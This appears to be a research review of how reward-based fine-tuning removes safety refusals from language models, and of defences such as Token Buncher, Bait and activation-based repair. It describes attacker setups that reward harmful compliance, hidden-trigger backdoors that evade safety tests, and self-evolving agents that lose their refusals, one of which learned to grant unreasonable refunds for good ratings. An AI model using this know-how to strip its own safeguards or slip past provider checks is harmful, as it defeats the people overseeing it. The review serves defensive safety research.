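If recognition survives RL with a harmful reward, some common checks would miss the damage. The RL-trained Qwen model kept nearly all its scores on ordinary benchmarks and could still explain, in effect, that a harmful request deserved a refusal, so an evaluator who asked it to classify requests would have found nothing wrong. To find the problem, the evaluator would have had to give it harmful requests and read its answers. The heavily damaged SFT models, by contrast, would have failed an arithmetic test.

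Operators can also use a model's surviving recognition of harmful requests to detect them. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that compares the model's activations on a request with its average activations on 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It needs no second model and classifies the request before the model starts to answer. It caught 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama-2 had accepted, 59.3% for Llama-3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to screen requests, caught 45.5%, 37.3% and 59.4% of the corresponding sets.

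Zhao and colleagues expect the detector to survive fine-tuning like theirs because the signal it reads hardly changed. Kabir and Tiganj's results suggest that it would also work after harmful RL, though neither study tested this. It would be riskier to rely on after SFT of unknown severity. After either kind of training, the detector and an instruction to reflect protect only a hosted model, since someone who runs the weights privately can remove both.

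Another option is to ask a model about its own behaviour. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models made broadly misaligned by fine-tuning showed some awareness of the change, and that this awareness shifted after further training realigned them. Such self-reports might help check whether realignment has worked, but a model that has only lost its refusals may not describe itself in the same way.

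### Putting refusals back

Kabir and Tiganj tested whether they could restore refusals by correcting the activations along one direction, taken from the original model. For a given prompt, let a be the trained model's position along the refusal direction v, and a₀ the original model's position on the same prompt. The correction changes the trained model's activations h to

h + λ(a₀ − a)v

With λ = 1, the position along v returns to its original value and the rest of the activations stay the same. If the original model was at 8 and the trained model is at 2, the correction adds 6 units of v. The researchers tried many layers and values of λ and compared the results with corrections along random directions.

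The correction largely repaired the directly edited models, partly repaired the RL models and did almost nothing for the SFT models. The RL models had kept much more of their original position along the direction v than the SFT models, so there was less to restore. Restoring the rest brought back only some of the refusals, so RL must also have changed something outside this direction. In the SFT models, restoring the signal failed to produce refusals, which suggests that later layers no longer responded to it. That could be due to SFT on harmful answers in particular, or to how badly these runs had damaged the models.

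Results from ordinary fine-tuning favour the second explanation. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, repaired published versions of Llama-2-7b-chat and Gemma-2-9b-it that other groups had fine-tuned on medical, legal or financial material. They made a permanent change to the weights of one layer, so that its output h becomes

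h + α(r · Πh)r

where r is the original model's refusal direction, α sets the strength and Π keeps only the part of the output that is most active on harmful prompts. The added amount depends on r · Πh, which is the refusal signal already present in that part. The method can therefore amplify a weakened signal but cannot replace a missing one. In the medical version of Llama-2, the signal written along the refusal direction was only about a quarter weaker than in the original model.

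The repair worked best on the financial version of Gemma. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 21% to zero on plain requests and from 71.8% to 7.0% on harmful requests about finance. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 1.3 points, and accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from 91.0% to 86.0%. The Llama-2 versions already refused plain requests before the repair, so their results mainly show its effect on jailbreaks and specialist questions, where the gains were less consistent. On financial requests, harmful answers fell only from 8.5% to 7.0%. Chhabra and colleagues tuned the strength of the change for each model, and anyone repairing an unfamiliar model would have to do the same.

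Targeting a single direction may be too narrow for some models. *SafeEvo* (2026) found that several sets of components in the same model could each support refusal, and that these sets changed gradually during SFT-based safety training. Strong corrections can also damage other abilities. When Nguyen and colleagues pushed their Llama models' activations hard towards refusal, accuracy on a sample of general-knowledge questions fell from roughly 30% to almost zero, while their Gemma models were hardly affected.

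More training is the obvious alternative, but RL's smaller changes to the model may be a disadvantage here. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) started with models whose refusals the researchers had removed by editing the weights. SFT on general instructions restored much of the refusal behaviour, although only about 0.1% of the training answers were refusals. RLHF with a reward model that scored harmful answers low changed the models little. The researchers do not formally compare the two runs, because they used different data and the SFT run was more than twice as long. The models had also lost their refusals through editing, not fine-tuning. It is still unknown whether a model eroded by RL would recover more easily than one eroded by SFT, given the same repair training.

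## Whether protections designed for supervised fine-tuning hold against reward-based training

Refusals are hard to restore reliably once a model has lost them, so researchers also try to prevent the loss. They designed most of these defences to stop attackers who use SFT. Feng and colleagues tested four of them against RL with a harmful reward, and none gave much protection. Two newer defences, Token Buncher and Bait, target RL directly and did far better, though the evidence for each comes from the group that designed it and from fairly small models.

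### Why RL needs different protection

A provider can screen the answers in an SFT dataset, but in an RL job the harm comes from the reward function. A customer who rewards compliance can upload the same files as one who rewards refusals, since only the scores differ. On some services, the customer's own program computes those scores and sends the provider nothing else.

Some defences work without reading the training data, by changing the model before release so that later harmful training works slowly or ruins the model. Their designers usually simulate harmful SFT and train the model to resist it. Feng and colleagues argue that this works because SFT moves a model towards fixed answers along a fairly stable path. In RL, the training text depends on what the model writes and which answers score well, so the designer has no single path to simulate.

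### Four SFT defences against a harmful reward

Feng and colleagues tested these defences:

- RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal activations on harmful text, to destroy the information it would need to write harmful answers.
- CTRAP sets a trap in the weights, so that updates in a harmful direction also destroy the model's general command of language.
- Booster simulates a small step of harmful training and adjusts the model so that such a step achieves less.
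- SEAM also links harmful training to a collapse in general ability.

They applied each defence to the three models from their comparison of SFT and RL, then trained the defended models on a harmful reward with each of four RL algorithms. The table shows their published results, averaged over the models and algorithms, and includes Token Buncher, their own defence.

| Defence | Harmful answers before RL | Harmful answers after RL | WMDP-evil after RL | Ordinary tasks before RL |
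|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 62.9% | 54.0% | 64.0% |
| RepNoise | 4.3% | 61.7% | 49.6% | 52.3% |
| CTRAP | 0.8% | 55.4% | 41.3% | 42.2% |
| Booster | 0.1% | 52.8% | 29.7% | 45.4% |
| SEAM | 4.4% | 56.6% | 42.8% | 40.2% |
| Token Buncher | 0.0% | 0.6% | 7.6% | 63.8% |

(Harmful answers are the mean of HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Ordinary tasks are the mean of GSM8K, MATH and MMLU-Pro.)

All four defences designed for supervised fine-tuning made the models safer before the attack. Their protection disappeared within about 50 training steps, and more than half of the models' answers were harmful after the attack.

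Feng and colleagues summarise the reductions in harm as 2.7% for RepNoise, 10.1% for CTRAP and 52.4% for Token Buncher, but these figures do not match their detailed results. In their table, RepNoise lowers the harm rate after RL by 1.2 percentage points, CTRAP by 7.5 and Token Buncher by 62.3, which are reductions of about 2%, 12% and 99% relative to the undefended rate. The three methods rank in the same order in every version, but Token Buncher's reduction is larger in the detailed results than in the summary.

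Models defended with CTRAP or Booster scored lower on WMDP-evil after the attack, so they may have been less useful for expert harmful tasks. Some of the drop probably comes from the defences themselves, though, because both had already reduced the models' performance on ordinary tasks by roughly a third before any attack. Feng and colleagues used each method's default settings, and more careful tuning might have done less damage.

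Their main comparison also lacks a harmful SFT run on the same defended models, and they rely on earlier papers for the claim that these defences resist SFT. The results show that the defences fail against RL, but not how much better they would have done against SFT under the same conditions. In 2024, Rosati and colleagues, who had also designed RepNoise, had already found in preliminary experiments that harmful RL could get past existing defences.

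### The idea behind Token Buncher

GRPO gets no learning signal when all the answers in a group receive the same score. Token Buncher is designed to create this situation by making the model's answers to harmful requests so similar that an attacker's reward function scores them all the same.

Feng and colleagues measure variety by entropy. For the next token, it is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out.

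They also prove a limit on how strongly RL can push a model with low entropy:

‖∇J(θ)‖ ≤ C √H̄

Here J is the attacker's objective, the expected reward minus a KL penalty. Its gradient, ∇J(θ), is the direction in which training moves the weights θ, and ‖·‖ denotes the gradient's length. H̄ is the expected entropy of the model's answers to the attacker's requests, and C is a constant.

The proof treats each complete answer y as one option with probability π(y). For a single request, the gradient with respect to the model's raw scores is the average of

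A(y) · (e_y − π)

where A(y) is the reward minus the penalty, π is the list of all the answers' probabilities, and e_y is a list with 1 for answer y and 0 for the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of this average is at most

A_max · √(1 − Σ π(y)²)

where A_max is the largest size that A(y) can have. The quantity 1 − Σ π(y)² is the chance that two independently sampled answers differ, and it is never larger than the entropy. The length is therefore at most A_max √H. To get from raw scores to weights, Feng and colleagues multiply by L, a limit on how strongly the weights affect the scores. Averaging over requests then gives the bound, with C = L · A_max.

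Suppose a model has only two possible answers and refuses 99% of the time. Its entropy is about 0.056, and the square root of that is 0.24. If it refuses 99.99% of the time, the entropy is about 0.001 and the square root is 0.032. Compliance is now a hundred times rarer, but the bound is only about seven times smaller. A defender therefore has to push entropy very low for the bound to be informative.

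The bound is also limited as a guarantee because it assumes that the trained model is still close to the reference model, which Feng and colleagues describe as a condition of early training. It also restricts the gradient rather than the change in the weights. Their experiments used AdamW, a common optimiser that rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a small gradient can still produce a sizeable step. The theorem gives a good reason to expect harmful RL to stall, but experiments are needed to confirm it.

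### How Token Buncher works

Feng and colleagues first tried lowering the entropy directly, by minimising it as a loss on a set of harmful requests. This reduced the share of StrongREJECT requests that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered harmfully after harmful RL from 78.6% to 42.5%, but reduced the share on HarmBench only from 45.0% to 40.5%. The model still gave varied answers to some of the attacker's requests, and RL reinforced the harmful answers. The model also kept most of its ability, scoring 56.4% on WMDP-evil.

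The final method deals with both problems:

1. The developer collects harmful requests and a smaller set of ordinary ones.
2. The model samples several answers to each harmful request, and GRPO rewards answers with low average entropy. Because the model explores its own possible answers, the effect generalises better to new requests.
3. On ordinary requests, the reward favours staying close to the original model's output probabilities, to preserve normal behaviour.
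4. After the first eighth of training, these steps alternate with another kind of update, called the Token Noiser. It trains the model to put 99% of the probability on the next token of its safe answer and to spread the remaining 1% at random over all other tokens.

The entropy reward strengthens refusals because the models already refused most harmful requests when the defence began. The reward alone doesn't favour refusals over harmful answers, since a model that always gave the same harmful answer would also have low entropy.

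The random 1% has almost no effect on normal use because the model rarely samples those tokens. But harmful RL has to move probability from the refusal to other tokens. In an ordinary model, the next most likely tokens still form sensible text, so the attack can produce a fluent harmful answer. After the Token Noiser, much of what ranks below the refusal is random, so the attack amplifies nonsense. The defence can therefore still work if the low entropy fails to stop training.

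After harmful RL, a large judge model graded the harmfulness of the models' answers at about 9.0 out of 10 on average for undefended models and about 0.9 for models with Token Buncher. On WMDP-evil, the defended models averaged 7.6% after the attack, about half the score of the original models before any attack, so they had become less useful for harmful expert tasks.

The defence had little effect on performance on ordinary tasks. Feng and colleagues report that the average score fell by 0.3% of its original value, or about 0.2 points. Performance on a creativity test, where a loss of variety might do most harm, also fell by 0.3%. Refusals of harmless requests rose more. On the safe half of XSTest, compliance fell by 2.4 to 3.2 points depending on the model, though compliance on the unsafe half fell from 18–33% to 1.5–9.5%. The SFT defences were far more disruptive. With RepNoise, for instance,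 the models complied with fewer than half of the safe prompts.

Customers could still fine-tune a protected model. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned a number puzzle by SFT and school mathematics by RL about as quickly with the defence as without it. The protection also survived this training. When Feng and colleagues applied harmful RL after the SFT, after the RL, or after DPO on general preference data, at most 1% of the model's answers were harmful in each case.

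The main test may overstate how well the defence works, because the defender and the attacker both drew their harmful requests from BeaverTails. Feng and colleagues tabulate attempts to defeat the defence, and harm rates stayed below 4% in all but one, where they reached about 14%. They acknowledge that protection depends on how wide a range of harmful requests the developer trains on.

Token Buncher's entropy bound also doesn't apply to SFT, because an SFT dataset supplies the answers and training can proceed no matter how similar the model's own answers are. Feng and colleagues therefore present the method as something to combine with an SFT defence such as SEAM. An SFT defence likewise can't simply replace a defence against reward-based training.

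### Bait and the reward function

Bait, which Huang and colleagues designed for hosted services, leaves the model alone and tests the customer's reward function while training runs. It assumes that the customer supplies the requests and the scores, and that the provider samples the answers and updates the weights. The provider first trains a separate model to answer harmful requests. During the customer's job, the defence then works as follows:

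1. For some groups of answers, the provider secretly replaces a few of the model's answers with ones from the harmful model. These are the bait.
2. The customer's reward function scores the whole group without knowing which answers are bait.
3. The provider subtracts the average score of the other answers from the average score of the bait.
4. If the result is zero or more, the provider treats the reward as harmful and reverses the sign of every score in that group.
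5. The model learns from the scores of its own answers only. The bait is left out of the update.

For example, suppose two bait answers score 8 and 9, and the model's own four answers score 0, 0, 0 and 4. The bait averages 8.5 and the model's answers average 1, so the provider reverses the scores. Training then discourages the answer that scored 4, the most harmful of the four, instead of reinforcing it, and the attacker's reward function helps train the model to refuse.

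Huang and colleagues report that Bait missed about 5% of the groups scored by a harmful reward on average, and that this rate stayed below 10% throughout training. Bait also raised false alarms on up to 75% of harmless groups early in training, though this share fell as the model improved.

Most of those false alarms occurred because the model at first solved almost none of the ordinary tasks, so its answers and the bait all scored zero. Bait treats a difference of zero as a warning. These false alarms did not slow learning, because reversing a set of zeros changes nothing. However, the ordinary tasks in these experiments used right-or-wrong rewards. A judge model that gives finer scores would produce fewer ties, and a false alarm could then reverse a useful training signal.

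The theoretical guarantee on missed detections is much weaker than the measured rate:

chance of a miss ≤ 2 exp(−mβ² / 2C²)

Here m is the smaller of the number of bait answers and the number of other answers, β is the expected gap between the average scores of the two kinds of answer, and C is the highest possible score. With six bait answers in a group of 24, a gap of 7 and scores from 0 to 10, the bound is about 46%.

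Huang and colleagues tested Bait on jobs that mixed harmful requests with an ordinary task:

| Ordinary task | Harm score, no defence | Harm score, Bait | Task accuracy, no defence | Task accuracy, Bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZPoints (a number game) | 28.6 ± 2.9 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 91.9% ± 4.5 | 95.7% ± 2.0 |
| AlfWorld (household tasks in text) | 59.4 ± 5.4 | 14.5 ± 11.5 | 50.1% ± 4.0 | 49.1% ± 7.9 |
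| WebShop (online shopping) | 61.1 ± 1.4 | 22.0 ± 14.0 | 62.0% ± 3.8 | 61.1% ± 5.7 |

(Each figure is an average of three runs. Harm scores come from a judge model and are not shares of harmful answers.)

On EZPoints, the model's harm score had been 6.75 before training, so Bait prevented essentially all of the increase without reducing accuracy. It also lowered the scores of three Qwen3-VL models from 11.2–37.1 without a defence to 7.0–9.5. The other two tasks used a smaller model, and results varied widely between runs. On WebShop, the average was 22.0 with a spread of 14.0, so Bait worked much less well in at least one run.

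The harmful model and the attacker used different requests and judges, which makes the test more realistic. Bait also worked when the attacker's requests came from another dataset. Huang and colleagues tried to defeat Bait using knowledge of its design, but this did not significantly raise the harm score in the standard configuration.

The defence increased computing time by only 3.8%, but the second model increased memory use by 46.7%. The provider also has to send harmful answers to customers for scoring, so a customer who is an attacker receives answers to some of their harmful requests. Huang and colleagues do not include this among the defence's drawbacks.

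Bait would also miss erosion that happens as a side effect. A reward for correct mathematics or successful searches does not give harmful answers higher scores, so the test would detect nothing even if the model's refusals were weakening. Bait has not yet run on a commercial service. Huang and colleagues carried out their attack through Tinker but could not test Bait there, because customers cannot change how Tinker handles sampling and updates. Tinker may also suit Bait less well than a service that runs the whole training loop, since Tinker's customers write much of the loop themselves.

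### What providers check

According to OpenAI's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning, an automated system screens the training and test files when a job starts. When training ends, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including violence, hate, self-harm instructions and advice on illegal acts. If the model fails too many tests in any category, OpenAI blocks its deployment and tells the customer which category it failed. OpenAI also runs safety screening on models saved when a customer pauses a job.

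Customer posts on OpenAI's forum show these checks in use, though the jobs were not necessarily RL. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer says OpenAI blocked a training file as unsafe although none of its examples had triggered the company's public moderation tool. The job log in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* shows a refusal test run after training. An internal error stopped the test and the whole job failed, so OpenAI apparently withholds a model by default when a check can't finish.

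Testing the finished model for safety is useful against RL because the test can detect harmful behavior whether the model learned it from example answers or from a reward. But the test can catch only behavior that its prompts bring out. For instance, Qi and colleagues' model with a hidden trigger phrase looked almost as safe as the original when tested without the phrase.

OpenAI also limits what can serve as a reward. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that customers could not use humans, other companies' models or fine-tuned models as graders, and that moderation was on by default. However, a permitted grader could still favour the wrong answers. The safety section of OpenAI's guide covers the finished model but does not describe a test of what the grader rewards, which Bait is meant to provide.

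Few customers now face these checks because OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Since 2 July 2026, it has accepted new fine-tuning jobs only from organisations that had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.

Microsoft's fine-tuning platform requires each RL job to declare one of five types of grader, according to its technical reference *Create a fine-tuning job*: an exact text match, a measure of text similarity, Python code, a model that assigns scores, or a combination of graders. Microsoft therefore receives a description of the reward with each job, and could in principle inspect it or test it on known harmful answers before training starts. A provider that receives only scores from the customer's computer has to infer what the reward favours, as Bait does.

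Contracts are another form of control. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) sets conditions for using the models the company releases, including modified versions. Anyone who uses them through Tinker must also accept Tinker's terms. These rules give the company grounds to act against a customer, but they don't show what a reward function favours.

### Models that anyone can download

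None of the provider's checks apply when someone downloads a model's weights and trains it on their own hardware. The provider cannot insert bait answers or refuse to deploy the result. A usage policy may still apply, but the provider has no direct way of knowing that anyone has broken it.

Once a model's weights are released, only a defence already built into them can help. Token Buncher is designed to work this way. It cannot protect older models that people have already downloaded, and a developer who later finds a weakness in it cannot repair the copies in circulation. Feng and colleagues assume an attacker who has the resources for fine-tuning but not for much longer retraining. They describe the method as a first attempt and expect attackers to find better ways around it.

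## What repeated updates do to refusals over time

Most of the studies described so far train a model once and then test it. A deployed model may go through many rounds of training, because its owner adds tasks, corrects faults or lets an agent learn from its own work. A drop of a few points in the refusal rate per round would matter a great deal if the drops kept adding up.

In experiments that fine-tune models over several rounds, SFT on harmless data makes them less safe overall, but the decline tends to slow and sometimes partly reverses. RL on tasks that the model generates itself leads to a similar pattern. It is still uncertain which method does more damage over many rounds, because no known study trains the same model on the same sequence of tasks with each method and counts refusals after every round.

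### A sequence of different tasks

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples and its own LoRA adapter, which they merged into the model before starting the next task. They tried all six task orders and, after each task, measured the share of 240 HarmBench requests that the model answered harmfully. Before any fine-tuning, that share was 52.1% for Mistral and 5.8% for Llama.

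| Order of tasks | Mistral, after each task | Llama, after each task |
|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 59.2% → 72.5% → 76.2% | 30.4% → 30.4% → 43.3% |
| Science, summaries, code | 65.4% → 72.9% → 57.9% | 10.4% → 22.1% → 19.6% |
| Summaries, code, science | 68.3% → 66.2% → 74.6% | 28.7% → 30.4% → 52.1% |
| Code, science, summaries | 59.2% → 75.0% → 73.8% | 30.4% → 34.6% → 33.8% |
| Summaries, science, code | 68.3% → 75.8% → 67.1% | 28.7% → 38.8% → 24.6% |
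| Science, code, summaries | 65.4% → 62.5% → 62.5% | 10.4% → 22.1% → 27.9% |
| Average | 64.3% → 70.8% → 68.7% | 23.2% → 29.7% → 33.5% |

Both models ended up more harmful than they began, whatever the order of the tasks. On average, the first task caused almost three quarters of Mistral's total increase in harmfulness and more than 60% of Llama's.

The effect of a task also depended on what came before it. Science questions raised Llama's rate by less than 5 points when they came first, but by 13 and 22 points when they came last. Code lowered the rate for both models when it came last. A developer who tests a task on a fresh model therefore learns little about how that task will affect a model that has already had other training.

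A model that has just trained on code might give fewer harmful answers because it answers harmful questions badly, rather than because its refusals have come back. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado counted refusals separately, on 60 other harmful requests, but report only averages over three orders. Llama's refusals fell from 97% to 64% and Mistral's from 72% to 15%.

Splitting 5,000 code examples into three rounds raised Mistral's rate of harmful answers more than a single round of 5,000 did, but this was not true for Llama. Mistral's rate rose by 17.5 points after three rounds, compared with 7.1 after one. Llama's rose by 22.9 points, slightly less than the 24.6 after one round. A third model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, lost much less safety in the mixed sequences, where its average rate rose only from 2.1% to 8.5%.

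In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn. Its safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and finally 24.9. The decline sped up over the first three rounds and then slowed. They attribute the slowdown to the refusal rate approaching a floor.

Refusals can explain only part of that decline. The score is the average of a refusal rate, a truthfulness score and a bias score, so losing every refusal would lower it by at most 33.3 points. It fell by 66.5, so truthfulness and bias must have worsened greatly too. That is surprising because the model's general knowledge, measured by MMLU, had fallen by only 1.3 points after three rounds. The averaging could also explain why Guo and colleagues found that task order had almost no effect, with scores between 40.5 and 44.9 after three rounds in every order.

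The amount of training may explain why some sequences of updates weaken refusals most at the start and others in the middle. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes a test in which a safety-trained model was trained further on 1,000 to 10,000 harmless examples from Alpaca. Its harm score barely changed with the smallest amounts, rose steeply in the middle of the range and then levelled off. A model could therefore pass a safety test after one small round of training and still be close to the point where its harm score rises steeply.

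*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proposes that refusals mostly decline over repeated updates because fine-tuning tends to pull the weights back towards their pretrained values, from before the model had any safety training. The partial recoveries in the table suggest that the new task's effect can sometimes outweigh this pull.

### Sequences of RL tasks

A model forgets less in a single round of RL than in one of SFT, which Chen and colleagues attribute to RL's training on the model's own current answers. This advantage seems to carry over to sequences of ordinary tasks. *Taming the Implicit* (2026) compares the two methods on a sequence of tasks with images and text. Models trained with the RL algorithms GRPO and RLOO forgot substantially less over the whole sequence than those trained with SFT, though a third RL algorithm, ReMax, remained vulnerable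 to forgetting. Even with GRPO and RLOO, models forgot little in the earlier stages and most of the forgetting came in a few later ones, so a few good rounds of RL don't guarantee that the next will go well.

Sequential SFT can erase almost all of a skill. In *SAPD* (2026), an agent trained by SFT completed 51.6% of online shopping tasks after its first round of training, 22.7% after a second round on household tasks, and 2.3% after a third on search. An agent trained with the paper's own method, which learns from agents' recorded experience, still completed 50.8% of the shopping tasks after the third round.

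The reported results from these two studies cover task skills, not refusals, so they don't show whether safety would follow the same course.

### Safety RL followed by another update

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, used RL to teach models to refuse, then trained them further with SFT on Alpaca, SFT on GSM8K, or RL for helpfulness on UltraFeedback. For the first round, they compared ordinary GRPO with Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), a modified version meant to preserve refusals through later training.

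GRPO raises the average reward of the model's current answers, while FRPO is meant to raise the reward that would remain after the worst later update of a given size. During safety training, FRPO trains the model π to maximize the lowest safety reward earned by any model Q within a KL divergence of ρ from π.

Nobody could check every Q, but the worst one is the ideal result of RL with the sign of the reward reversed. It multiplies π's probability for each answer y by exp(−r(y)/λ) and rescales, where r is the safety reward and λ depends on ρ. FRPO in effect prepares the model for a harmful reward of limited strength. For each prompt, FRPO then maximises

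−λ log E[exp(−r(y)/λ)]

with the usual KL penalty subtracted. E is the average over π's answers.

Suppose one model gets a reward of 0.9 on every answer, while another gets 1 on 90% of its answers and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.9, so they score the same under GRPO's objective. With λ = 0.2, FRPO's formula gives 0.90 for the first and 0.45 for the second. FRPO penalises rare harmful answers heavily because later training could make them common. As λ grows, the formula approaches the plain average, so FRPO approaches GRPO.

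Sabbaghi and colleagues estimate that the best λ is about the standard deviation of the rewards divided by √(2ρ). With a standard deviation of 0.07 and ρ between 0.02 and 0.3, the formula gives a λ of roughly 0.09 to 0.35, and 0.2 worked best in their trials. This agreement supports the formula less than it seems to, because the derivation measures KL over whole answers, whereas they took ρ from the KL per token, which is much smaller for a long answer.

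They trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B instruct models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. GRPO and FRPO produced about equally safe models before the second round. The paper plots the later refusal rates as curves and gives no exact figures for them:

- **SFT on Alpaca:** The FRPO models kept higher refusal rates on HarmBench than the GRPO models, and the highest of all the models in a wider comparison.
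- **SFT on GSM8K:** Mistral's refusals fell more sharply than Qwen's. FRPO preserved more of them in both models, with the larger benefit for Mistral.
- **RL on UltraFeedback:** Safety fell in every model as measured by StrongREJECT. FRPO with a small λ preserved more of it but gained slightly less helpfulness than GRPO.

FRPO preserved refusals without preventing the models from learning. On GSM8K, the Mistral model trained with FRPO rose from 48.7% to 56.2%, and the one trained with GRPO rose from 48.4% to 55.5%. After later RL, though, choosing between FRPO and GRPO meant trading off safety and helpfulness. UltraFeedback also made the models' answers longer, and StrongREJECT grades detail, so some of the measured loss of safety could come from more detailed harmful answers rather than fewer refusals.

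A similar experiment tested mathematics instead of safety. RL with either GRPO or FRPO brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 73.0% on MATH500. SFT on code then lowered the GRPO model to 42.3% and the FRPO model with λ = 2 to 64.5%, while both improved at coding by about 5 points. Learning a behaviour through RL therefore doesn't protect it from later SFT.

FRPO helps only if later training moves the model far enough. The GRPO models kept a higher safety reward while the KL divergence was small, but the FRPO models overtook them as the divergence grew. Each model had only one further round of fine-tuning, so any claim about five or ten rounds would be extrapolation. Successive rounds could move a model beyond the KL range that FRPO prepared it for.

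### Which stage sets safety in Gemini

Commercial developers also run SFT and RL in sequence, but they rarely publish how each stage affects safety. An exception is Google DeepMind's 2026 forum post *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*. The company's interpretability researchers fine-tuned pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's usual SFT data, then compared the resulting models with the production versions, which had also been through later stages such as RL.

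The two kinds of model scored much the same on tests of unsafe answers to harmful prompts, unnecessary refusals, moral dilemmas and cheating on a programming task. The researchers also checked responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. They concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety behaviour, which they had not expected.

On this evidence, Gemini's later training neither added nor removed much safety. But the comparison measures only the net effect, so RL on reasoning could have weakened refusals and safety RL could have restored them without changing the final scores.

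In the comments, one reader argued that Google's safety RL might simply be ineffective, in which case the result would be weak evidence about RL at other companies, and added that the tests might miss the properties that RL changes. Another asked how the models scored before SFT, since nobody can separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining without those scores. A third asked what counted as SFT, and whether it included training on the outputs of a model with a special system prompt.

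The third question matters most for comparing the two methods. If the SFT data included answers from an earlier model trained by RL, the new model would pick up some of RL's influence from them. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT on such answers can closely reproduce the effect of RL. Google DeepMind also warns against applying the finding to other model families and says it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

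### Agents that train on their own experience

Some agents improve by inventing tasks, attempting them and learning from the results. Nobody selects their training data in advance, so developers have fewer chances to notice a problem or add safety examples.

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) has the clearest data on how refusal rates change during training in models that start with high ones. It followed instruct models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families through 500 steps of self-training with two methods, EVOL-RL and Absolute Zero. In Absolute Zero, one model alternates between proposing coding problems and solving them. Refusal rates started at 96–99%, fell by 15 to 20 points in the first 200 steps, then fell more slowly and settled at about 70–75%.

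That loss of roughly 25 points is far larger than the 2.3-point average rise in harmful answers that Cho and colleagues' instruct models showed after RL on mathematics and code. Cho's team stopped training early and used fixed problems, while the self-evolving models kept training on problems they had written themselves. Either difference could help explain the gap, as could the different tests the two studies used. The paper reporting the larger loss calls it an inherent risk of unconstrained self-evolution, which is a strong conclusion to draw from two algorithms.

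Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured safety on HarmBench every 10 steps during 200 steps of Absolute Zero training. Safety declined gradually in both models, Qwen2.5-7B and its coding version. Qwen2.5-7B had only been pretrained, so its results show a weakening tendency to answer safely rather than the loss of trained refusals.

Shao and colleagues also compared published Absolute Zero models of 7 and 14 billion parameters with the models they started from. All of them had become less safe, and the coding versions refused fewer requests for harmful code.

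Agents with safety training also became less safe. This happened to an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct after it trained in environments and on tasks that the system had generated. A computer-use agent that had refused harmful instructions carried them out after self-training and no longer avoided phishing sites.

An agent can also change without weight updates, by storing lessons in a memory that it reads before each task. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B build such a memory over three rounds. Its refusal rate on harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, while its rate of successful harmful answers rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

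Memory can also cause a sudden failure. In a simulated customer service job, an agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had linked refunds with good ratings, and its safety had dropped sharply.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents for up to 800 steps and found persistent losses in safety even when all the experience was harmless. Agents in real use could keep learning for much longer, and the effect on their refusals is unknown.

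In *SEABench* (2026), agents that had evolved failed 43.9% of 720 safety tests, while the same agents had failed none before evolving. The 720 tests seem to be cases that the original agents had already handled safely, because across all 3,435 attempts the original agents failed 24% of the time and the evolved ones 32%. The loss across all attempts is still clear, but it is about 8 points instead of 44.

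### Replay, penalties and retesting

Developers can try to stop the losses by mixing safety examples into each round (replay), penalising changes in the model's answers, or testing after each round and repairing any damage. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared the first two using the same 500 examples, which they added to the 5,000 for each task. The 500 consisted of 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers.

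Replay trained the model to reproduce these answers. The alternative, distillation, trained it to match the original model's raw scores for every possible next token, which works much like a KL penalty on the safety prompts. The results after three tasks, averaged over three orders, were:

| Model and method | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench-hard |
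|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral, no protection | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Mistral, replay | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral, distillation | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Mistral, both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama, before training | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama, no protection | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Llama, replay | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama, distillation | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
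| Llama, both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

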